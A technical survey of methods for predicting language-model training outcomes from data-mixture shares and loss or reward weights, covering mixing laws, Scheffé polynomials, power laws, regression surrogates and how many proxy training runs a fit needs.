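# Predicting fine-tuning outcomes from data mixture or objective weights with few training runs

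## What is being predicted, and from what

Developers train a large language model on text from many sources. They choose what share of the text comes from each source and, if training has several objectives, how much weight each one gets. Mixture prediction means estimating how a model would turn out under a given choice of shares and weights without training a model on that choice. Developers train a modest number of models on different settings, fit a formula or a statistical model to the results, and use the fit to predict the results of settings they did not try. Most research on mixture prediction concerns pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) calls the same problem "underexplored" for supervised fine-tuning, a later stage that helps turn a general text predictor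 into an assistant.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers to questions and requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give the one a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pool of examples can stay fixed in SFT, while in online reinforcement learning the model's own output keeps changing it. A reinforcement learning mixture therefore consists of prompts rather than finished text.

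### Mixture weights and the simplex

A domain is one group of training data. For example, a developer might have three domains: instructions (everyday requests with good answers), mathematics and code. The mixture weights are the shares of training data from each domain, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). They are non-negative and sum to one, so any two fix the third, and all possible mixtures together form a triangle. Each corner is a mixture of one domain, each edge leaves one domain out, and the centre gives all three equal shares. Two domains give a line segment and four give a tetrahedron. The general name for these shapes is a simplex. Raising the code share lowers at least one other share, so a measured "effect of code" is always the effect of replacing other data with code.

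A dataset's share of the mixture also depends on whether developers count examples or tokens. In SFT, they commonly compute the loss on the answers alone, so long questions add to a dataset's token count without contributing to the loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, drew equal numbers of tokens from web text and mathematics problems. After they masked the questions and the beginning of each document, web text supplied 56.4% of the tokens that entered the loss and mathematics 43.6%.

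Trying a grid of mixtures, the obvious way to find a good one, is practical only for a few domains because the number of mixtures grows quickly. If shares vary in steps of one eighth and can be zero, there are 45 mixtures for three domains and 1,287 for six. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the three-domain grid and trained on 32 of its mixtures, after dropping those that would have exhausted a domain's text. The same approach would be infeasible for the 64 domains that *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) ended up with while preparing the pretraining data of the Olmo 3 models, because steps of one eighth would give more than ten billion mixtures.

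### Train, fit, optimize

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, formulate the choice of mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the model, finding the parameters θ(k) that minimize the training loss for a given mixture k. The outer problem is to find the k whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out text. Evaluating each k directly requires a complete training run. A surrogate avoids most of that computation by using a function that takes little compute to predict the outcome from the mixture weights.

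*Olmix* breaks the common procedure into three steps. Developers first pick a set of mixtures and train one small or short proxy run on each. They then fit the surrogate to the mixtures and their outcomes. Last, they search for the mixture with the best predicted outcome and use it for the full-size target run. The search takes seconds because it involves no training. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed this pattern for pretraining, with 512 proxy runs over 17 domains.

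Strictly, the surrogate predicts the outcome of another proxy run. Applying it to the target run assumes that mixtures that are good at small scale are still good at large scale. The search also needs to limit how often data is repeated. If a developer has 10 million tokens of code and plans a run of 100 million, a code share of 0.4 means passing through the code four times. Chen and colleagues found that most earlier methods treated the supply of data as unlimited, and they added a cap on repetition to the last step, which changed the proposed mixture considerably. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so a cap is likely to restrict the choice of mixture there too.

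### Which outcome, and how good a prediction

The easiest outcome to predict is validation loss, the average negative log probability the model gives each actual next token in held-out text. Every token adds a measurement, which keeps noise low, and the loss tends to change smoothly as the data mixture changes. Developers can also compute it separately for each domain. Ye and colleagues predicted one loss per domain, then summed the losses, weighting each by its domain's share of the validation text.

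A benchmark score, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, is closer to what users want but harder to work with. A nearly correct answer scores the same as nonsense, and a small model may stay near the guessing rate on any mixture. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on a plain mixture of web text and mathematics scored 31.4% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. With scores this close to guessing, a surrogate has little signal for distinguishing mixtures. The surrogates in *Olmix* instead predict the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, over 52 benchmark tasks. This measure keeps the benchmark's content and has most of the smoothness of a loss.

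Behavioural outcomes, such as refusal rate, raise different problems. Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Developers want it high on dangerous requests and low on harmless ones, so they need at least two predictions and a decision about how to trade one against the other. A person or an automated grader must also judge each answer, which adds error. Behaviour may not change smoothly with the data mixture or objective weights, either. Even in pretraining, Li and colleagues note, earlier work found thresholds in what models learn as a domain's share rises. A smooth surrogate fitted on one side of a threshold would predict badly on the other.

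How good a prediction has to be depends on its use. Absolute error is the gap between predicted and observed values. Ye and colleagues fitted their law to 24 of their 32 mixtures and tested it on the other eight. On code from GitHub, the average error in the loss was 0.037, against 0.876 for always guessing the midpoint of the observed range. Rank correlation measures how well the surrogate puts mixtures in the right order, on a scale from -1 to 1. Mao and Du (2026) observe in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* that *RegMix* relies mainly on ranking because moving from small to large models requires only that the order carry over. A larger model will have a lower loss on every mixture, but the order may stay the same. Regret is how much worse the chosen mixture performs than the best one.

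The three can disagree. Suppose four mixtures A, B, C and D have true losses of 2.00, 2.02, 2.10 and 2.40.

| Predicted losses for A, B, C, D | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30, 2.32, 2.40, 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.03, 2.01, 2.10, 2.40 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 2.00, 2.02, 2.40, 2.10 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0 |

The surrogate with by far the smallest error is the only one that picks the wrong mixture. Regret is the right measure for someone who only wants the best mixture, because mistakes among the bad mixtures don't matter to them. A developer who must keep wrongful refusals under 2% needs an accurate prediction of the refusal rate itself. Regret is also the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody knows the true best point on the simplex. Studies can compare the chosen mixture only with others that have been trained, so the regret they find is a lower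 bound.

### Data shares and objective weights

Objective weights set how much each loss or reward term counts. For reinforcement learning with several rewards, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard form, which multiplies each reward r_k by a weight w_k, sums the results, and optionally includes a KL penalty of strength β to keep the new model close to a reference model. The weights need not sum to one. Their overall size matters as well as their ratios, because in the plain form of the objective, doubling all the reward weights has the same effect on the balance between rewards and KL penalty as halving β. Two rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, usually score the same answer, so there is no separate set of brevity examples to sample more often.

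For losses on separate domains the two kinds of weight lie much closer together. Let p_i be the probability of drawing an example from domain i, w_i the factor on its loss, and g_i the average gradient in that domain, meaning the direction and size of the parameter change that its examples call for. The expected gradient of one draw is

p_1 w_1 g_1 + p_2 w_2 g_2 + p_3 w_3 g_3.

The expected gradient depends on the shares p_i and loss weights w_i only through their products p_i w_i. If the shares are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and all loss weights are one, doubling the loss weight on code, the third source, gives 0.5 g_1 + 0.3 g_2 + 0.4 g_3. Drawing code twice as often relative to the other two instead gives shares of (0.417, 0.25, 0.333), and the expected gradient is the same sum divided by 1.2. Rescaling the loss weights or the learning rate removes that factor. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and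 colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence in general for training that uses the whole dataset at every step.

A surrogate fitted to data shares can't be assumed to work for loss weights without new runs, because training uses small random batches, in which the two methods differ in noise. A code example with ten times the weight appears rarely and changes the parameters a lot each time, while ten times as many ordinary code examples change them in small steps. Li and colleagues tested this on translation from English, with 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The variance of the gradient size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with the matching sampling shares, and sampling converged faster. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about stability from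 theory. Sampling a domain more often is not always better than raising its loss weight, though. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* that the extra draws should go to domains whose gradients vary most, while the loss weight should reflect how reliable a domain's data are.

Sampling a domain more often and raising its loss weight differ more when data are finite. Sampling a small domain more often repeats its examples, while raising its loss weight does not. In a second pair of languages, French and Romanian, the heavily sampled Romanian began to overfit before French had finished improving. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues held the data fixed at seven parts web text to one part mathematics and doubled only the loss weight on mathematics. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.7% to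 38.6%, and MMLU rose by 0.9 points. These are single runs, and the MMLU gain is small enough to be chance, but the GSM8K gain is hard to dismiss. Two models trained with identical data shares can therefore score very differently, and a surrogate with only those shares as input would predict the same score for both.

Adaptive optimizers break the equality even for the average step. Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer, divides each parameter's average gradient by the root of its average squared gradient. If only code examples affect a parameter, always with gradient g, and each step uses one example that is code with probability p, the average gradient is pg and the average square is pg². The typical step is therefore proportional to √p. Doubling the loss weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the step doesn't change. Doubling the sampling rate raises it to √(2p), about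 41% more. Most parameters respond to several domains, so the cancellation is only partial, but changing a domain's loss weight still doesn't have the same effect as changing its data share by the same factor.

The weight assigned to a reward may be a poor guide to its effect on training, and changing that weight can have no effect at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Doubling every reward on mathematics prompts therefore changes nothing, while drawing those prompts twice as often changes the update. The division also discards information about the size of reward differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 2 and 0 produce the same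 training signal as totals of 1 and 0. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all score about the same.

### From Scheffé to fitted mixing laws

In 1958, long before language models, Henry Scheffé published polynomials for experiments on mixtures, where the outcome depends on the proportions of the ingredients, as the taste of a food does. Language-model developers long set their proportions by hand or through trial runs that took a lot of computation. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice with two small models. The first is trained normally and serves as a reference. While the second trains, the loss weights rise on the domains where it lags furthest behind the reference, and the average of those weights becomes the sampling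 shares for a large model. Using loss weights as sampling shares relies on the equivalence above. With 280-million-parameter models and 8% of the large run's computation, Xie and colleagues found shares that let an 8-billion-parameter model reach the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. However, DoReMi recommends one mixture and doesn't forecast the outcome of any other. Fitted laws, which forecast the outcome of every possible mixture, followed when Ye and colleagues posted theirs in March 2024. *RegMix* replaced the formula with general-purpose regression, and Mao and Du later fitted Scheffé's polynomials to the *RegMix* runs.

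## Formulas that relate mixture weights to loss

### The log-linear law

Ye and colleagues arrived at their law by starting with only two domains, code from GitHub and a collection of web text called Pile-CC. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, with between 25% and 75% code, and measured the loss on each domain. After they subtracted a constant from the losses, the logarithm of the remainder was a straight-line function of the domain's share. The loss itself is then a constant plus an exponential. For m domains, this becomes the log-linear mixing law:

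f(p) = c + exp(a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2 + ... + a_m p_m).

Here f(p) is the predicted loss on one task, where a task is anything with its own measured loss, such as held-out text from one domain. The p_j are the mixture weights, and c is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. A model trained only on domain j has a predicted loss of c + exp(a_j).

The law has m + 1 parameters per task: c and one coefficient per domain. Ye and colleagues count m + 2 because they put an extra factor k in front of the exponential. This factor is redundant because the shares sum to one, so adding ln k to every coefficient has the same effect as multiplying the exponential by k. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient as a sign that the domain helps with the task, but in their version all the coefficients can shift by the same amount while k cancels the change, so only differences between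 coefficients have a fixed meaning. If a_1 is smaller than a_2, replacing data from domain 2 with data from domain 1 lowers the predicted loss.

Ye and colleagues used three domains to compare four ways of extending the two-domain exponential. One had a separate exponential for each domain and 2m + 1 coefficients. It predicted held-out mixtures about as well as the log-linear law, with average errors of 0.012 on books and 0.005 on web text, compared with 0.007 and 0.008 for the log-linear law. They preferred the log-linear law because it has fewer coefficients. A formula that multiplied the shares together inside the exponential did barely better than guessing on web text. Ye and colleagues write that "numerous function forms" can predict well, since shares lie between 0 and 1 and an untried mixture usually falls among mixtures already tried. Their experiments support the log-linear law as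 a compact description but don't show that it is the true formula.

A small example shows how the fit works. Take two domains with shares x and 1 − x, and let c = 1 and a = (−1, 0.5). The loss is 1 + exp(0.5 − 1.5x), so runs at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 give losses of 2.649, 1.779 and 1.368. A developer who knows only these three losses can recover c. Each half-step in x multiplies the part of the loss above c by the same factor, which means that

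(1.779 − c)² = (2.649 − c)(1.368 − c).

The c² terms cancel, leaving

c = (2.649 × 1.368 − 1.779²) / (2.649 + 1.368 − 2 × 1.779) = 0.459 / 0.459 = 1.

The coefficients follow from the corner runs: ln(2.649 − 1) = 0.5 and ln(1.368 − 1) = −1.

Real runs are noisy. If the middle loss is measured 0.02 too high, at 1.799, the same calculation gives c ≈ 0.92, an error almost four times as large as the measurement error. Predictions for mixtures between the runs change much less. At x = 0.25, the law now gives 2.152 instead of the true 2.133. A developer could safely use this fit to compare mixtures, but c is not a reliable estimate of the lowest loss that better data could reach. Fitting three parameters to three runs also leaves no run to check the fit against.

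### Why one task cannot do best at an interior mixture

Along any straight line through the simplex, the sum inside the exponential changes at a constant rate, so the predicted loss on a task rises along the whole line, falls along the whole line, or stays flat. Apart from ties, the best predicted mixture for a single task therefore takes all its data from the domain with the smallest coefficient. The formula cannot describe a task whose loss is lowest at a mixture of two domains and higher on either side.

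An interior optimum can appear when a developer adds up the losses of several tasks. Suppose the example has a second task with the coefficients swapped, (0.5, −1). The two tasks then have their lowest losses at opposite corners. The average of the two losses is 2.008 at either corner and 1.779 in the middle, so the best compromise is an even split. Each exponential curves upwards, and so does any sum of them with positive weights, so the sum has a single minimum that is easy to find.

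Ye and colleagues use the same idea when they have one overall loss and don't know what kinds of text make up the validation set. They treat the loss as a weighted sum over hidden tasks, each with its own log-linear law, and fit everything together. A single measured loss can then have an interior optimum. They usually assume 30 hidden tasks, and found that errors stayed low as long as the assumed number was at least the true number of domains. The resulting formula is much larger. With five domains and 30 hidden tasks, it has 151 parameters, even without the redundant ones.

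Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Aioli*, where they trained models on mixtures of books and C4, a set of web text. The loss on books fell as the share of books rose, but it rose again when the mixture was nearly all books. The log-linear law fitted these runs poorly, accounting on average for 55.8% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.558). The misfit did little harm when the goal was a low average loss over both domains, because that average is high anyway when the mixture is nearly all books. In one set of runs, the law recommended 17.6% books, and the best mixture on a grid had 20%. But a developer who cared only about books would have chosen a poor mixture by following the law, and the same could happen with a specialized fine-tuning task, such as the medical example discussed later.

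### Polynomials

The first-order Scheffé polynomial is a plain weighted average:

f(p) = β_1 p_1 + β_2 p_2 + ... + β_m p_m.

The linear formula has m parameters, and β_j is the predicted loss of a model trained on domain j alone. It needs no separate constant, because adding the same number to every β shifts every prediction by that number. The predicted surface is flat, so the best mixture for one task again puts all the weight on one domain. This time, summing the losses of several tasks doesn't change that, because a sum of flat surfaces is flat.

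The second-order polynomial adds a term β_ij p_i p_j for every pair of domains, which brings the number of terms to m(m + 1)/2. The 17 domains of *RegMix* give 17 single terms and 136 pair terms, or 153 in total. A pair term is zero if either domain is absent. In a mixture of only two domains, it has its largest effect at an even split, where it equals a quarter of β_ij. If β_ij is negative, the two domains together give a lower loss than one would expect from averaging their separate results.

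The log-linear law lacks this. Suppose training on domain 2 alone gives a loss of 2.2, an even split gives 1.85, and domain 1 alone gives 2.0. The even split's loss is 0.25 below the average of the two single-domain losses, 2.1, so β_12 = −1. The fitted curve reaches its minimum loss of 1.84 at 60% domain 1. With two domains, an interior optimum exists whenever β_12 is negative and larger in size than the difference between the single-domain losses. Fitting the log-linear law to the same three losses gives a floor of c = 1.955. This is higher than the even split's loss, which is impossible for a floor, so the log-linear law does not apply here.

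Mao and Du found many such effects when they fitted the polynomial to the *RegMix* runs. Several domains that looked weak by their single terms lowered the loss when combined with others, especially web text, so ranking domains one by one would have undervalued them. Because many of the 153 terms are likely to be weak or unstable, they penalized the size of the coefficients, which sets the weakest ones to zero. Their interpretation applies only to the validation loss they chose, and a pair term could have the opposite sign for another task.

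### Power laws

In *BIMIX*, Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a power law in a domain's own share:

L_i = (A_i / p_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i).

L_i is the loss on domain i and s is the number of training steps. The exponent β_i is unrelated to the Scheffé coefficients. Ge and colleagues derived the formula from plots with logarithmic axes, in which a domain's loss fell in a straight line as its share rose. They count five coefficients per domain, but only four are independent because A_i multiplies both B_i and C_i. If every run has the same length, only two remain.

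With α_i = 0.1, halving a domain's share raises its loss by about 7%, whether the share drops from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. The formula therefore predicts that most of a domain's benefit comes from its first few percent. It also treats the other domains as interchangeable, so replacing books with code doesn't change the predicted loss on mathematics if the share of mathematics stays the same. *BIMIX* can't represent data from one domain lowering the loss on another, which the log-linear law and the pair terms both can.

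A power law predicts infinite loss on a domain whose share is zero. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason, since a model that has never seen a domain still does moderately well on it thanks to what it learned from other domains. If a developer uses the formula to minimize a weighted sum of losses over all domains, the recommended mixture will always include some data from each, regardless of the results of the fitted runs. According to *Olmix*, AutoScale also fits a power law, using 2m + 1 runs at the target model's size.

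Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, describe a more flexible formula by Shukor and colleagues, which they call the additive law. For a fixed model size and training length, it is

L_i = E_i + 1 / (C_i1 p_1^γ_i1 + ... + C_im p_m^γ_im).

Each domain now has its own strength and exponent, which gives 2m + 1 parameters per task. The loss stays finite unless every useful domain is missing. If the exponents are below one, a single task can have an interior optimum. For example, with two domains, E = 1, both strengths equal to 1 and both exponents equal to 0.5, the loss is 2 when all the weight is on one domain and 1.71 at an even split.

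The full additive law also has terms for model size and training length. These terms do not involve the mixture, so the law implies that mixtures rank essentially the same at every scale, as Chen and colleagues observe in their survey. The log-linear law has no term for model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes one of several extensions whose tests are discussed later in this report.

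### Boosted trees

Liu and colleagues' main surrogate in *RegMix* is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree divides mixtures into groups using thresholds, such as "more than 30% web text", and assigns one number to each group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.

Trees have no set number of parameters. When Dai and Zheng refitted the *RegMix* surrogate, they allowed 100 trees with up to 31 groups each, or as many as 3,100 values per task. Trees can approximate almost any shape, including an interior optimum or a sudden jump. But their predictions change only in steps, so an optimizer has no slope to follow, and the prediction stays constant beyond the outermost threshold. *RegMix* also tried ordinary linear regression, which on the simplex is the first-order Scheffé polynomial. *Aioli*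 reports an R² of 0.87 for this linear model, lower than for most of the log-linear fits below.

The table compares the formulas for one task, with training length and model size fixed.

| Surrogate | Parameters for m domains | For 17 domains | Can one task do best at an interior mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear law | m + 1 | 18 | No |
| First-order Scheffé | m | 17 | No |
| Second-order Scheffé | m(m + 1)/2 | 153 | Yes |
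| Power law in own share | 2 | 2 | No |
| Additive law | 2m + 1 | 35 | Yes, if exponents are below one |
| Boosted trees | Not fixed | Up to thousands | Yes |

A Gaussian process can also represent interior optima, and it estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It is most useful for methods that choose runs one at a time. Models with more parameters generally need more runs to fit, and the next section compares these requirements.

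### A good form with bad parameters

A formula can fail because it has the wrong shape or because its parameters are badly set. *Aioli* tests the two separately. To test the shape, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, code, books, papers and reference text. Three combinations had two domains, two had three, and one had all seven. The log-linear law reached an average R² of 0.991 across the combinations, with a minimum of 0.987. These figures measure how well the law fits the mixtures they trained on, not how well it predicts new ones. Still, for two domains they fitted three parameters to nine mixtures with five random seeds each, so a wrong shape could easily have produced a poor fit.

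The fit stayed good when training began from an existing model. The average R² was 0.982 starting from a half-trained Pythia-160M, a small public model, and 0.991 starting from the fully pretrained one. For instruction fine-tuning with nine tasks, 50 random mixtures and 1,000 training steps, the average dropped to 0.888, with tasks ranging from 0.977 for summarizing news articles to 0.662 for judging whether a film review is positive. The log-linear law clearly carries over to fine-tuning in part, but on some tasks it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, perhaps because of noise or because the true relationship has a different shape.

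To study the parameters, Chen, Hu and colleagues turned to methods that adjust the mixture while a model trains. They proved that three of these, DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It, can all be written with the same formula for the loss after the next stretch of training:

new L_i = old L_i − (A_i1 p_1 + ... + A_im p_m).

The methods differ in how they set A_ij, the amount by which data from domain j lowers the loss on domain i. DoReMi, for instance, uses only each domain's effect on itself and sets A_ij to zero when i and j differ.

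Chen, Hu and colleagues estimated the true values by continuing training from one checkpoint on many mixtures. The formula fitted well, with an average R² of 0.947, but the values used by the three methods were often far from the fitted ones. Ignoring effects between domains could reverse which domain should get the larger share. In a mixture of arXiv papers and Stack Exchange questions, the full fit gave a total benefit of 0.274 for the papers and 0.282 for the questions, which favours the questions. Refitting with only each domain's effect on itself gave 0.284 and 0.238, which favours the papers.

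None of the three methods beat equal shares in all six settings. In the worst case, DoReMi raised the average perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 6.9 points. Methods whose values were closer to the fitted ones tended to do better, though closeness accounted for only about half of the variation in their results (R² = 0.491). Chen, Hu and colleagues then built a method, also called Aioli, that estimates the effects during the training run and so needs no extra runs. It beat equal shares in all six settings, by an average of 0.27 points, which is a small gain for perplexities between 16 and 47.

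Chen, Hu and colleagues left the log-linear law out of their comparison of parameters because developers fit its parameters directly to complete runs, so they differ from the best values only through estimation error. That error can still be large. With ten extra runs, the law beat equal shares in four of the six settings but did 1.6 points worse than equal shares in the setting with all seven domains, where each task has eight parameters. Chen, Hu and colleagues suspect that ten runs were too few. The same formula had an R² of 0.997 on those domains when they fitted it to 40 mixtures, so its shape was not the problem.

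### What theory can derive

The formulas so far are empirical. Dai and Zheng try to derive one from assumptions about what a model learns. They treat knowledge as a long list of skills whose frequencies follow a power law within each domain, so some are common and most are rare. They assume that domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but share no rare ones. They also assume that a model can learn only N skills, which is enough to cover all the shared ones, and that training fills the remaining capacity with the rare skills that lower the training loss most.

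Suppose a model learns the x_i most frequent skills of domain i. The skills it misses add q_i x_i^(−b_i) to the loss on that domain, where q_i and b_i depend on how costly and how common the rare skills are. Training on a mixture then amounts to choosing x_1, ..., x_m to minimize

p_1 q_1 x_1^(−b_1) + ... + p_m q_m x_m^(−b_m)

without exceeding the available room. At the optimum, one more skill must be worth the same in every domain. With b_i = 1, equal q_i and few shared skills, this makes x_i proportional to the square root of p_i. A domain with 80% of the data gets twice as much room as a domain with 20%, rather than four times as much. The loss on one domain also depends on the shares of all the others, because they compete for the same room.

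This first model has an obvious flaw, as Dai and Zheng point out. The best training mixture is always the mixture on which the developer will test the model, since training and testing then minimize the same sum. In practice the two often differ a lot. Their second model replaces skills with directions in a linear regression trained on each example once, which adds an error from seeing too few examples:

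L_i = q_i x_i^(−b_i) + V_i (D p_i)^(−v_i) + E_i.

D is the total amount of training data, so D p_i is the amount from domain i, and V_i and v_i set how fast the added error shrinks. Under this formula, domains that are harder to learn should get a larger share of the training data than they have in the test data. The formula has five parameters per domain, or 85 for 17 domains, compared with 323 for a separate log-linear law for each domain in the version with the extra factor.

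Dai and Zheng fitted both models to 64 one-billion-parameter runs from *RegMix*. On held-out mixtures, the second had an average relative error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, 3.0% for *BIMIX* and 7.0% for the log-linear law. In absolute terms, however, the log-linear law's error of 0.059 is close to the additive law's 0.052 and far below the 0.144 of *BIMIX*. The comparison was also uneven. The new formula and *BIMIX* both give an infinite loss at a share of zero, so for such formulas Dai and Zheng dropped the observations in which the domain had no data.

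The derivation explains why shares of other domains matter and why the best training mixture can differ from the test mixture, but it yields a competitor to the log-linear law rather than the law itself. It also cannot explain why books benefited from web text, because it assumes that each domain has separate rare skills. Under that assumption, raising a domain's share always lowers its loss, so training on that domain alone is always best for it. Dai and Zheng tested the assumption on synthetic data and found that errors stayed low with up to 40% of the rare skills shared. The fit therefore tolerates some overlap, but synthetic data cannot show how much real domains overlap.

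A second theory does allow one domain to help another. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studies linear regression, but assumes that the same rule generates the answers in every domain. Domains differ in their noise and in which directions of the input vary most, so data from an auxiliary domain can provide information about directions that rarely vary in the target domain. Wu and colleagues consider two domains whose variation falls off as a power law along the same directions. They prove that, for some combinations of variation and relative dataset sizes, the error on the target shrinks at a faster rate with both datasets than with either alone. They found a similar pattern in small language models.

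The result compares using two datasets together to using each one alone. It doesn't directly show what happens when a developer moves a few percent of a fixed total from one domain to another. But it covers loss weights as well as data, because multiplying a domain's loss by a factor is equivalent, in the regression, to rescaling that domain's inputs and noise, whereas drawing more examples adds information.

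Older theory is further from a usable surrogate. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) reviews proofs that training on several sources together can give a tighter error bound than training on each separately, if the sources are similar enough and the model is large enough. Such a bound caps the error but doesn't predict the loss for a particular mixture.

### Outside the sampled mixtures

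A derivation from simplified assumptions or a high R² does not show how well a formula predicts loss for mixtures that nobody has trained on. Researchers who develop these formulas often avoid mixtures near the edges of the simplex, where at least one domain has little or no weight. In their first experiment, Ye and colleagues kept each domain's share between 25% and 75%. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept it between 10% and 90% in the two-domain runs in *Aioli*. When they added runs with only one domain, the loss in those runs departed from the linear formula that fitted the others.

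The worked example shows that two formulas can agree closely within the range of mixtures tested and still disagree outside it. Suppose a developer trains only at x = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and gets the exact losses 2.649, 2.133 and 1.779. The log-linear law and the second-order Scheffé polynomial each have three parameters for two domains, so both pass through all three points. Between x = 0 and x = 0.5, their predictions never differ by more than 0.005, which is less than the noise in many training runs. At x = 1, however, the log-linear law predicts a loss of 1.368 and the polynomial predicts 1.554. The log-linear law predicts the lowest loss when all the data comes from the first domain, while the polynomial predicts it at 92%.

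Measurement error can also make the prediction wrong, even with the right formula. If the developer correctly chooses the log-linear law but the loss measured at x = 0.25 is 0.02 too high, the predicted loss at x = 1 drops to 1.282, an error more than four times as large as the measurement error. A run at or near x = 1 would expose both problems, and when the formula is in doubt, making the first three runs more precise can't replace it.

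## How many training runs a fit needs

Extra runs near the edge of the simplex guard against a wrong formula, but every run takes computation. Published methods differ widely in how many runs they use. The table lists the counts that Chen and colleagues collected for *Olmix*, where m is the number of domains. CLIMB and ADMIRE-BayesOpt choose their mixtures in stages (see the next section), while the other methods fix all their mixtures before training starts.

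| Method | Domains | Runs | Runs per domain | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RegMix* | 17 | 512 | 30 | Boosted trees |
| ADMIRE-BayesOpt | 17 | 101 | 6 | Gaussian process |
| CLIMB | 21 | 112 | 5 | Boosted trees |
| *Olmix* | m | 3(m + 1) | Just over 3 | Log-linear law |
| *Data Mixing Laws* | 7 | 20 | 3 | Log-linear law |
| AutoScale | m | 2m + 1 | Just over 2 | Power law |
| *BIMIX* | m | 4 | 4/m | Power law |

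The number of runs varies partly because the surrogates differ. Each run gives a measurement for every task, so the number of runs needed depends on the number of parameters per task, not the total. Four runs can determine the two parameters per task of *BIMIX* at a fixed training length, but not the eight that the log-linear law has for seven domains.

### RegMix and its 512 random mixtures

Liu and colleagues worked with 17 domains of the Pile, a public collection of text. They drew each mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that sum to one. The distribution has one positive setting per domain, and they made these settings proportional to the amount of text in each domain, so that the average mixture matches the domains' natural shares. They then multiplied all the settings by a factor between 0.1 and 5 to control how far single mixtures stray from that average.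 Small factors give mixtures that one or two domains dominate, and the mixtures move closer to the natural shares as the factor grows. The runs therefore include extreme mixtures, but few in which a domain with little text has a large share.

The researchers trained 512 models, each with one million parameters, on different mixtures for one billion tokens each, and recorded each model's validation loss on web text. They fitted a linear regression and a set of boosted trees to the results. Predicting the loss of a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds, so they could search by brute force. They then averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained the large model on that average. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so all 512 runs together use about 2% of the computation of a single run with one billion parameters and 25 billion tokens.

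On 256 mixtures outside the 512 training runs, the trees reached a rank correlation of 0.985 and the linear regression 0.901. The trees' figure may be slightly high because, as Chen and colleagues noticed, the same mixtures were used both to decide when to stop adding trees and to report the result. Mao and Du later fitted a second-order Scheffé polynomial to the same 512 runs and got 0.937, so at this number of runs the trees fairly clearly rank first, the polynomial second and the linear regression third.

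Liu and colleagues also compared sets of 64, 128 and 512 models with different training lengths. Training each model for longer stopped helping after about 0.25 billion tokens, but adding models kept improving predictions up to 512 models, especially for the trees. The surrogate ranked mixtures better with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each than with 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each, although both sets use 102 billion tokens in total. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many short runs to a few long ones, as long as each run is long enough for its loss to reflect the mixture. The comparison doesn't show that 512 models are necessary.

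### Three runs per parameter

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of runs sufficient to fit the log-linear law. They divided a large web corpus into 24 domains by topic, such as health, politics and software development, and also tested subsets of the 6, 12 and 18 largest. With m domains, the law has m + 1 parameters per task, so a unique fit needs at least m + 1 runs. They used run sets of c(m + 1) for c from 1 to 5, or 7 to 35 runs for six domains and 25 to 125 for 24. For each run set, they fitted the law, found the mixture with the best predicted average over the benchmark tasks, and measured the performance of a 30-million-parameter model trained on that mixture. The error was the gap between this performance and that of the best mixture from any run set for the same domains. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

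The error curves for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains nearly coincide when plotted against c. The error falls steeply at first and is close to zero at c = 3, 4 and 5, so Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs. This means 21 runs for six domains, 75 for 24 and 195 for 64. By the same rule, the 13 runs of a fine-tuning experiment described later would be enough for three domains. One-billion-parameter models, tested with 6 and 24 domains and c up to 4, gave similar curves.

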